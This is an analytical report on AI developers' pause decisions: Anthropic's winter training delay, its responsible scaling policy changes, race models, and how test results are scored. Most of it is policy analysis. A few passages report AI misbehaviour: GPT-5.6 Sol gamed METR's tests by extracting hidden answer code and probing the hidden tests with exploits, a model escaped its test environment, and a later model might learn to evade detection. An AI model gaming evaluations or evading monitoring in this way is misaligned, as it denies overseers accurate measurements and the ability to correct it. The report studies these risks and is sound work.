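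The setback could also be larger. If each model helps to build the next, a late model delays its successors and deprives researchers of a better tool for six weeks or longer, since six weeks is Anthropic's minimum.

Computing is the other large cost. Chips that sit idle for six weeks lose about 11.5 percent of their output for the year. If a company's pretraining chips cost a hypothetical $1 billion a year, leaving them all idle for that long would waste about $115 million. The company has little reason to do that, since it can use them for RL, safety tests or serving customers. A planned delay wastes the least, because the company can schedule other work in advance. After a sudden halt like OpenAI's in July, engineers have to find new uses for the chips while they are still working out what went wrong.

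OpenAI said its security work resulted in "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Some of the burden continues after training restarts, because the monitoring that OpenAI now requires takes up about a sixth of the computing on the jobs it covers, or more than eight weeks' worth over a year. For those jobs, the permanent safeguard could therefore take up about four times as much computing in a year as the two-week pause to install it did. A company that considers only the length of a pause may underestimate the burden of meeting the conditions for ending it.

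Anthropic appears to have lost more by restricting a model than by delaying one. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". For those four months it had a finished model that it could not sell widely. During the winter delay it has kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and customers will notice the delay only when the next model arrives late, if at all.

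### How fast Anthropic was moving

How much a developer loses by stopping training also depends on how fast it would otherwise have progressed. METR's researchers studied this inside Anthropic for 11 weeks, using internal data and staff interviews, and published their findings on 5 November. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

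At that speed, Anthropic makes as much progress in six weeks as it previously made in about 11 (confidence interval 9 to 17). The delay is therefore a larger sacrifice than its length suggests, provided that rivals have not accelerated as much.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it, around 80 percent according to Tech Trenches, to Anthropic's own use of AI. If so, the winter delay, which puts off one large training run, leaves most of the cause in place. Staff can still use the unreleased models that finished training between July and October, though Anthropic now waits 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next.

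The evidence has weaknesses. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Those figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help. The benchmark estimate is sounder, but it relies on an index that Anthropic adapted from one kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation. METR's broader estimate of the speed-up had a wide range, from about 1.3 to 3. METR also limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and a company can get much better at those without getting equally better at choosing research directions.

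Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The central figures are inconclusive. If AI caused about 80 percent of a 1.9-fold speed-up, it would account for a factor of roughly 1.7, a little short of doubling, but the confidence interval extends well past two.

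Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted a large part of the report. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would also show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is fair, because helping others accelerate would make the problem worse. McCandlish added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic also had a financial interest in the outcome, because it was two weeks from selling shares and the claim that its products are improving twice as fast would appeal to investors.

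### The share price

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent, to $106.45, on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay. That rise alone does not show that investors reward caution.

That conclusion is unsafe because MSCI, the stock index compiler, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes as of the close that same day, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* had reported. Funds that track those indexes have to hold the shares, so they had to buy regardless of what Amodei wrote. Tech Trenches reported a rise of about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, so more than half of the day's gain came later, and index funds tend to trade near the close.

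The shares were also swinging widely. Anthropic had sold them at $83 on listing, and the German article *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) records a low of $73.85 on 25 November. By the last close before the announcement they had recovered to about $92. Three days after the announcement they closed at $121.04, up 8.3 percent on the same day as news that they would join another index. A one-day rise of 15.9 percent is less remarkable for a share that moved this much within ten days.

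Anthropic had disclosed the delay a month earlier, in the risk factors section of its prospectus. It warned there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Investors who bought at the listing could take that into account.

The share price shows at most that a short delay to a future model did not drive investors away. They had little reason to leave, since Anthropic was still selling the same products as the week before. Executives who have to withdraw a profitable product, or miss a release that customers have planned around, should not expect the same reaction.

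## Does one company's pause help if its competitors continue?

A company that is able to pause may still doubt that pausing would improve safety, because its competitors can keep building the same dangerous capabilities with weaker protections. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its general pledge to pause, giving this as its reason. Nine months later, it announced the delay to its next pretraining run.

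### From a pledge to a set of conditions

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". That sentence, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, contained no exception for what rivals were doing.

According to GovAI, an exception in Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI would help to stop it. In October 2024 Anthropic made this exception much broader, so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The reasoning was that Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it did so, it would have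 had to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the pledge. Anthropic now argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and more careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

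Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund point out in their GovAI analysis that Anthropic has changed its starting position. It used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) sets out when the company will still delay. The table follows the appendix, except for the last row, which covers a case the appendix leaves out.

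| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All the relevant competitors are careful | Strong evidence that each of them can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
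| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it reduces risk significantly more, at a cost Anthropic could match | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | | No promise to delay |

The last situation worries people most and is probably the most common. Anthropic covers it only with a general statement that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. It clarified this in April, five weeks after the new policy took effect.

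Anthropic also needs good evidence about its competitors before either promise to delay applies, and it concedes that it will often lack this evidence. Companies publish little about the models they use internally or are still training. Anthropic may therefore continue when it is unsure about its rivals, whereas under the old pledge it was supposed to stop when it was unsure about its own safeguards.

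"Highly capable" here covers only models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help terrorists build a biological weapon would not trigger either promise, although Anthropic has separately promised to keep its ASL-3 protections on such models.

On 10 November Anthropic determined that it had met the research threshold, which made the appendix relevant. But neither promise to delay seems to have applied, because OpenAI and Google were close behind or level, and Anthropic is unlikely to have had strong evidence that every competitor had its risks under control. Anthropic had already decided to delay pretraining anyway.

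### Why Anthropic gave up the pledge

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in an interview with TIME. According to Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*, he said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In further remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces, Kaplan said that if Anthropic stopped when it was adding no risk to what others were already doing, it would probably lose its understanding of the frontier.

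Kaplan was making two claims that need different evidence: that a pause would do no good, because rivals would create the danger anyway, and that it would do harm, because a careful company would lose its influence. Someone could accept the first and still think Anthropic should pause, if only to avoid being the company that causes the disaster.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

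Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy, was more concerned with how the pledge worked in practice. Staff understood it to mean that Anthropic would eventually have to protect its weights against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought models might reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that security ready by then, except by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting the company's models so heavily that the effect would be much the same. He did not think Anthropic should do either alone.

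He thought a pause by one company might be right in some circumstances, which he had written down privately, but he was not confident enough in his description of them to turn it into a commitment. He also said he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with a high-risk model if an industry-wide slowdown looked possible.

This is a sensible reason for flexibility, but flexibility also removes the main benefit of a commitment, which is that outsiders can predict what the company will do. If only Anthropic knows when it would pause, a rival that might be willing to pause under the same conditions can't know what those conditions are.

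### What the critics said

Mowshowitz thought it was better for Anthropic to admit that it would not keep the pledge than to break it later without warning. He still considered this a broken promise, because people had relied on the pledge. Anthropic employees had told critics that the conditions for a pause were clear. One critic, Oliver Habryka, set up a prediction market on whether the commitments would ever force Anthropic to pause, and by April 2026 the market stood at about zero.

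Mowshowitz also objected that, as he read it, the new policy lets Anthropic cross a threshold before its rivals, even when its own contribution to the risk is not small. The 2024 exception only let it follow a careless rival past one. The appendix partly addresses this by requiring Anthropic to delay if it has a clear and significant lead, but that does not help if Anthropic is only a few weeks ahead. He expected companies to use the carelessness of others as an excuse for almost any risk, and expected Anthropic's example to leave its rivals less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

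Researchers at GovAI were at first critical of Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause, but became more favourable. They saw three options for the company. It could keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind its competitors. It could keep the pledge but use the exception, which would give it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why and publish more about its risks, which was the option they preferred. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, so they believed that less was lost by dropping the pledge than it seemed.

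They did argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. A company that believes acting alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage has a strong reason to ask for rules that bind everyone. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding the reports that Anthropic had offered in exchange.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

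OpenAI already had an exception of its own. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, it may adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities without comparable protections. It must first:

- confirm rigorously that this has happened
- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
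- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim

OpenAI's approach is closer to Anthropic's 2024 exception than to Anthropic's current policy. OpenAI starts with a full set of requirements and must justify lowering them, so doubt about a rival favours keeping the safeguards.

The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but if one developer were very careless, every other company could lower its safeguards to slightly above that developer's level and still truthfully claim to be more careful. The requirement not to increase overall risk is therefore more important, and OpenAI itself judges whether it meets that requirement.

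OpenAI did not need the exception for Astra because it decided the model's safeguards were good enough. The exception would be most tempting to a developer whose safeguards were not ready when a rival released a similar model.

### A small model of the argument

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the danger depends mostly on which company finishes a powerful new system first. If the leading company finishes now, its system carries a risk of catastrophe *a*. If it pauses to work on safety, its system carries a lower risk *b*. Its rival's system carries a risk *r*. Let *q* be the chance that the pause lets the rival finish first.

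If the leader pauses, the overall risk is (1 − *q*)*b* + *qr*. The pause lowers the risk if this is below *a*. When the rival's system is more dangerous than the leader's would be after a pause, that means

*q* < (*a* − *b*) / (*r* − *b*).

Suppose the leading company's risk is 10 percent now and would be 4 percent after a pause, while its rival's risk is 16 percent. The pause lowers the overall risk if the chance of the rival overtaking the leader is less than 50 percent. If that chance is 30 percent, the overall risk falls from 10 to 7.6 percent, but if it is 60 percent, the overall risk rises to 11.2 percent.

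| Example | Leader now | Leader after pause | Rival | The pause lowers risk if the chance of being overtaken is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival somewhat more dangerous | 10% | 4% | 16% | 50% |
| Rival no more dangerous than the unpaused leader | 10% | 4% | 10% | 100% |
| Rival much more dangerous | 10% | 4% | 40% | 17% |
| Pause achieves little | 10% | 9% | 16% | 14% |

A pause by the leading company lowers the risk if its rival is no more dangerous than the leader would have been without a pause, unless the rival is certain to overtake. So a company that argues against pausing because others will continue also has to believe that they are more dangerous than it is and likely to get ahead.

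Companies are poorly placed to judge whether their rivals are more dangerous. Anthropic could plausibly estimate its own risk at 10 percent and OpenAI's at 16 percent, while OpenAI estimated the reverse. Each would then refuse to pause because it thought the other was more dangerous, and at least one would be wrong. An outside estimate would be more useful, but the assessors would need similar access to every leading developer.

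Having several rivals makes a pause riskier. If each of three rivals independently had a 20 percent chance of overtaking the company that paused, the chance of at least one doing so would be 49 percent, nearly the limit in the first example. But competition also weakens the argument for staying ahead, because a leader that does not pause may be overtaken too.

The model assumes that no rival can overtake the leader unless the leader pauses. This makes continuing look safer than it is, because a rival government could steal the leader's weights. Suppose there were a 20 percent chance that the rival would get there first even without a pause, through theft or faster research. The risk without a pause would then be 11.2 percent instead of 10, and the pause would help as long as the chance of being overtaken during it stayed below 60 percent. A pause to improve security can therefore protect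 a lead as well as shorten it. Anthropic said that protecting its weights was a main reason for the winter delay.

### It depends on the danger

The model fits a danger whose outcome depends largely on the first company to reach some ability, such as a system that automates AI research and escapes its developer's control. It fits misuse by customers less well, because the leader and its rival will usually both end up selling their systems.

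If different attackers use different models, each model adds to the risk. With the same invented numbers, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 24.4 percent if the leader releases its model now and 19.4 percent if it pauses first. The pause lowers the risk whatever the rival does, though most of the remaining risk comes from the rival.

Attackers may instead switch to whichever model helps them most easily. Then the risk stays at the rival's 16 percent whether or not the company pauses. Kaplan had this case in mind when he spoke of adding no risk. But pausing does no harm here either, except to the company. To show that pausing would make things worse, Anthropic has to rely on its other claim, that careful developers would lose influence.

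When the leading company pauses, users also have no equally capable model to switch to, because its rivals are behind. While Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, attackers could not simply buy an equally good model elsewhere. Switching becomes easier as rivals catch up, so a leader has reason to pause early, while a pause still keeps something dangerous out of circulation.

The claim about influence is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers study frontier models and publish safety methods that other developers can adopt, and the company would do less of this without a frontier model. But a pause of a few weeks would hardly end its research, and its existing models would remain available for most safety work. The claim is most convincing as an argument against a long or open-ended pause, which Karnofsky thought the old pledge might require.

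### Racing to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed the problem more formally in their 2013 paper *Racing to the precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the team's chosen safety level, and if it is unsafe, it causes a disaster for everyone.

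A team receives 1 if it wins and the AI is safe, and 0 after a disaster. If another team wins safely, the first team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At zero enmity, a team does not mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while at an enmity of 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by an amount *d* and chooses safety *s*. The other team can let the leader win, for an expected payoff of *s*(1 − *e*), or cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d* and win, for an expected payoff of about *s* − *d*. It prefers to cut its safety if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), that is, if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose safety as high as *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, before its rival has a reason to undercut it.

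With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead would raise that safety level to 0.4.

This supports a common reply to Kaplan, that a company can use its lead to work on safety. The chance of being overtaken was fixed in the small model above, but in the race it depends on how much the leader slows down. It stays low while the pause is shorter than the lead, then rises sharply. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is well ahead follows the same logic. The promise stops applying once the lead is no longer "significant", and Anthropic has not said how many months count as significant.

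Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams can increase the danger, and that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. If they all know that the race is close, they have a stronger reason to take risks. This complicates a policy that depends on knowing what competitors can do. But Anthropic also hopes that companies will show one another how careful they are, and the paper's result covers only knowledge of capabilities. Proof that a rival is taking precautions might reduce the danger.

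Unlike the race in the paper, a real one probably has no single winner, and disasters can happen before anyone finishes. More safety also does not always slow a company proportionally. Stronger classifiers use some computing power but do not stop the next training run, and Anthropic used product engineers for much of its security work last summer. The paper shows why a race can be dangerous even if nobody is naturally reckless, but it cannot measure how dangerous the current race is.

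### How long are the leads?

A company's lead over its competitors may limit how long it can usefully pause. Estimates of these leads differ, and most treat progress as a single scale, although a company may be ahead at hacking and behind in biology.

| Lead | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Between leading US companies | Rarely more than a few months | Amodei, November 2026 |
| US over Chinese developers | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Amodei, November 2026 |
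| US over Chinese developers | 7 months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 | Epoch AI, January 2026 |
| Best models over open-weight models | About 3 months on average | Epoch AI, October 2025 |

Amodei's figures appear in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He has a commercial interest in the subject and can see unreleased models only at his own company. Epoch's averages come from public models, so they miss any lead a company has in unreleased ones. They are also old for this field, and open models may have fallen further behind or caught up since.

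Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the US lead over China is larger than Amodei allows, especially in the ability to advance the frontier rather than follow it. A developer that mostly learns from the leader's published methods and model outputs will also slow down when the leader has nothing new to copy, so it would take longer to pass a paused leader than its current distance from the frontier suggests.

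As a rough calculation, suppose a US company's lead over its nearest US rival is equally likely to be any length from one to five months. Suppose also that the rival continues at full speed and each day of a pause shortens the lead by a day. The rival then has about a 10 percent chance of overtaking the company during a six-week pause and a 50 percent chance during a three-month pause. With the invented risks in the first row of the earlier table, the company should pause for less than three months.

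Now suppose the company's only serious rival is Chinese, the lead is equally likely to be anything from six to twelve months, and the rival's system is much more dangerous, at 40 percent. The chance of being overtaken must stay below 17 percent, which allows a pause of up to seven months. The company can pause longer despite the greater danger because this rival is further behind. A US developer therefore has a weaker argument against a short pause if it cites China than if it cites its domestic competitors, which are much closer.

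A faster company can also regain a lead it lost by pausing. If Anthropic kept up the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR estimated and a rival still moved at the old rate, Anthropic would regain the lead it lost in a six-week halt within about seven weeks of restarting. If the rival had sped up equally, Anthropic would not regain it. Nobody outside these companies knows which case is closer to the truth.

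Anthropic gave up part of a lead by withholding Mythos from most customers. It lost sales and time, but it stayed at the frontier and could still do safety research. This is some evidence that a short period of restraint doesn't make a careful company irrelevant, though the evidence is limited because Anthropic kept using the model internally.

### Might rivals follow?

We have assumed so far that the rival continues at full speed whatever the leader does. But a pause might change the rival's behavior, and this could matter more than the months the leader loses.

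Amodei has long argued that responsible practices spread from one company to another, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He writes that this effect is stronger for the company in the lead, although its lead also speeds up everyone else.

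Some safety practices have spread between companies. According to GovAI, eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did. OpenAI also matched Anthropic's promise to host embedded evaluators, though Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given them quite the access it promised. These measures are much less of a burden than stopping a training run. A company loses little ground to its rivals by copying a framework, but if it copied a pause, it would give up the advantage it had just gained from the other company's pause.

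Karnofsky doubted the usual picture of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would prefer that everyone held back but races for fear of the other. He believed that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If so, offering to hold back would not get them to do the same.

Google's behavior in the autumn of 2026 fits his view better than Amodei's. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, a period that covers most of the time between Anthropic's prospectus and its announcement of the delay. Google had other reasons to release them, and companies plan releases long in advance, so this is weak evidence about how it would respond to a longer pause.

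OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training in the summer of 2026, without an agreement, each to deal with its own incidents. Because the halts came at about the same time, each company lost less ground to the other than it would have by stopping alone. A pause may be easiest to copy when the reason for it, such as a model escaping its test environment, obviously applies to the rival too.

In the small model, the chance of being overtaken that the leader can accept depends on how the rival responds to the pause. Suppose there were one chance in three that the rival would respond by taking equally good precautions, reducing its own risk from 16 to 4 percent. The rival's expected risk would be 12 percent, and the leader could accept a 75 percent chance of being overtaken instead of 50 percent. If the pause instead encouraged the rival to hurry, and its risk rose to 20 percent, the leader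 could accept only about a 38 percent chance. Whether a pause is worthwhile can therefore depend more on how others respond than on how long it lasts.

### A pause as a warning

A pause may also persuade people outside the industry. Researchers at GovAI argued that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal that the company took the risks seriously, and might have led to action on the shared problem. They wrote that publishing an alarming report and then releasing the model anyway will not cause the same reaction. A pause is a credible signal because it is expensive, and a company that only wanted attention would choose something cheaper.

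Karnofsky expected the opposite in the politics of early 2026. He thought Anthropic would look deluded and alarmist, while other developers would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also doubted that a company could prove the danger when it first came to believe in it. More than nine months after activating its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk they guard against was high, despite a randomised controlled trial and much other work.

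He also argued that a call for everyone to stop is most believable when it comes from the company in the lead, which weighs against the usual case for an early pause. If a company that has fallen behind makes the proposal, its rivals will suspect that it only wants time to catch up. This is a reason to stay in the lead only for a company that eventually makes the offer.

Anthropic's winter delay was a limited test of whether one company's pause helps. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which Anthropic had once counted as its closest ally. Freedom Bunker reported that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, said rules aimed at the leading companies would let them shut out newcomers. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026)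 reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, partly for security, and that Claude had made this faster.

A company's warning about a product it sells is easily lost among other messages. The winter delay was also hard to recognize as a warning, because Anthropic did not link it to any incident and outsiders could not verify it. A pause would be a much clearer warning if the company named the danger and let outsiders confirm that training had stopped.

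### Amodei's two positions

In one essay, Amodei dismissed a general pause as infeasible and announced that his company had delayed its next large training run while its competitors continued.

These positions are compatible if a company's pause must be no longer than its lead over competitors. Six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial", is probably still short enough. Anthropic also limited its losses. Mynavi News reports that small-scale research continued while dozens of technical staff, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, moved to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. A general halt of unknown length would be a very different sacrifice.

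The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Freedom Bunker reports that the pause will last until Anthropic is better at flagging misuse. Anthropic's rivals remain free to sell their own advanced models.

In February, Kaplan said that stopping training would not help anyone. He was objecting to a standing promise, and a company can reject that and still delay a particular run. But the delay makes little sense unless Anthropic thinks it can reduce risk by acting alone, at least for a while. Tech Trenches noticed a similar change. In June, Anthropic pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same, but in November it did not wait for them.

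Mowshowitz had written in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong about the new policy if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. The winter delay was arguably costly enough, but six weeks is short for an extended pause.

Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also expects great benefits from the technology and believes companies can build it safely, and neither of these reasons depends on whether others continue. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who mattered. If Amodei would still reject it, competitors are not the main obstacle, and an agreement that bound them would not lead him to support a pause.

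Anthropic will have to weigh the competition again in January, when it decides whether to extend the delay. In the rough calculation above, extending it from six weeks to three months would raise the chance of being overtaken by a US rival from about 10 percent to 50 percent, at which point a pause would no longer reduce the risk.

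## Can commercial pressure change how test results are read?

Before a developer weighs what its rivals will do, someone has to accept that its model has crossed a threshold. Tests seldom settle whether it has, and the people who decide work for the company that would lose money by delaying the model.

### Who decides, and where a reading can shift

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025 until February 2026, staff compiled a report arguing that a new model was far enough below each threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the argument was good enough. If it was not, the company had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The two officials shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the model was released. Outside experts could comment, but their comments could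 come too late to affect the decision, except on high-stakes questions.

The same two officials proposed changes to the policy, which the board approved after consulting the Trust. Either of them could decide what an unclear passage meant. They could therefore judge a test result, interpret the rule that applied to it and propose a different rule. At OpenAI, the leadership decides after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group.

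Between a test and a response, these people make four judgements, and each can change the outcome:

- which test to run, and how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities
- how to score the result
- what the threshold means
- what the required safeguard has to contain

The choice of test matters because a model can look harmless when testers have not drawn out what it can do. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. That month it also stopped committing to specific tests in advance, because early tests may miss new dangers or be triggered too soon, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Those are sound reasons, but a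 company that chooses its tests after it has the model may already know roughly how the model will do on each.

Developers also have room for judgment in choosing how to score a test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company counts a simulated network attack as a pass if the model succeeds at least once in 16 tries, but on a test of breaking into web applications it measures how often a single try succeeds. A model that succeeds in one try out of ten has an 81 percent chance of at least one success in 16, so it would usually pass under the first rule and score 10 percent under the second. Both rules are reasonable, because some attackers need only one success while others need to succeed reliably before anyone notices them.

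### How one model scored both 11 hours and 270 hours

In June, METR (2026) measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task that the model completes about half the time. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its trial submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts.

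| How the cheating counts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, with those attempts removed | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* put the lowest of METR's three estimates of the model's time horizon roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The highest estimate is at least 24 times as long, a gap of about a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

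How a developer should score an attempt in which the model cheats depends on the danger being tested for. If a model finds and exploits a flaw in the test environment to steal the answer, it has not done the research, so a developer testing whether it can automate AI research should count the attempt as a failure. But exploiting the flaw is hacking, so a developer testing cyber ability should count the same attempt as evidence of danger.

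METR judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. That is probably right. But because the test had broken down, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its judgement depended on what the testers already expected and on figures from the company under assessment.

Good results can be ambiguous too. METR found it mildly reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. It warned that if a later model appeared to misbehave much less, it might have learned to avoid detection.

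### Eight days before ASL-3

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote in its ASL-3 security requirements. The policy already did not require protection against states that specifically target Anthropic or against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new footnote extended this exclusion to all "sophisticated" insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised.

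Anthropic defines "sophisticated" by access rather than skill. The term covers anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer who can request an hour's access therefore counts as sophisticated, and ASL-3 no longer required Anthropic to protect the weights from that engineer.

Critics pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many people this covered, because Anthropic had not explained which systems "process" weights. It might be a handful of specialists or a large share of the technical staff. Criminal gangs, which ASL-3 still has to stop, often break in by taking over an employee's account, so it is hard to keep them out without also limiting what employees can do. It was also unclear who counted as an "insider". If the word means only Anthropic's own staff and contractors, Anthropic still has to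 protect the weights from people at the cloud companies that run its models.

Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued in the change log that the danger from a model that coaches novices comes from many people using it without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights, so excluding them hardly changes the risk. ASL-3 security also applied to a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job, and there Anthropic was mainly worried about the model sabotaging the company from inside.

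The argument about novices is plausible, although a thief might sell or publish a stolen model, and then many people would have it. The argument about research is weaker, because a rival or a government that stole such a model could use it to speed up its own work, whatever the model did inside Anthropic. With Opus 4, the question came up only for weapons, so the weaker argument did not yet matter much.

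The amendment raises the suspicion that Anthropic's security met the new rule but not the old one. Under the policy, a company that could not meet ASL-3 at once had to use interim measures that gave the same assurance or, in the extreme case, delete the model's weights. Amending a footnote is much easier. But Anthropic may also have met the old rule, or used interim measures until the amendment, and it has not published enough for outsiders to tell. It explained why it excluded these insiders, but not why it did so that week.

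Late changes can be honest, since a company understands a danger best just before it has to act and is supposed to use its own judgement under a voluntary policy. But outsiders who might have objected had only eight days to notice the changes.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and an "ambiguous" requirement

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and treated it as its first with High cyber ability. At that level, OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against the model's misbehavior before large-scale internal use. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not put them in place. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the group argued that this broke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

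OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any model with High cyber ability needed these safeguards. It said it had meant that a model needs them when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

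Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the original text ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because the company's previous, weaker model had already topped rankings for completing tasks unaided. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

OpenAI's own evidence was mixed. The company admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on stand-ins. In the same document, it wrote that the model's hacking results suggested improved autonomy over long tasks, and US government testers saw the model keep making progress on difficult problems for tens of hours. OpenAI's conclusion could still be correct, because a model can get better at long tasks without being able to sabotage a company undetected.

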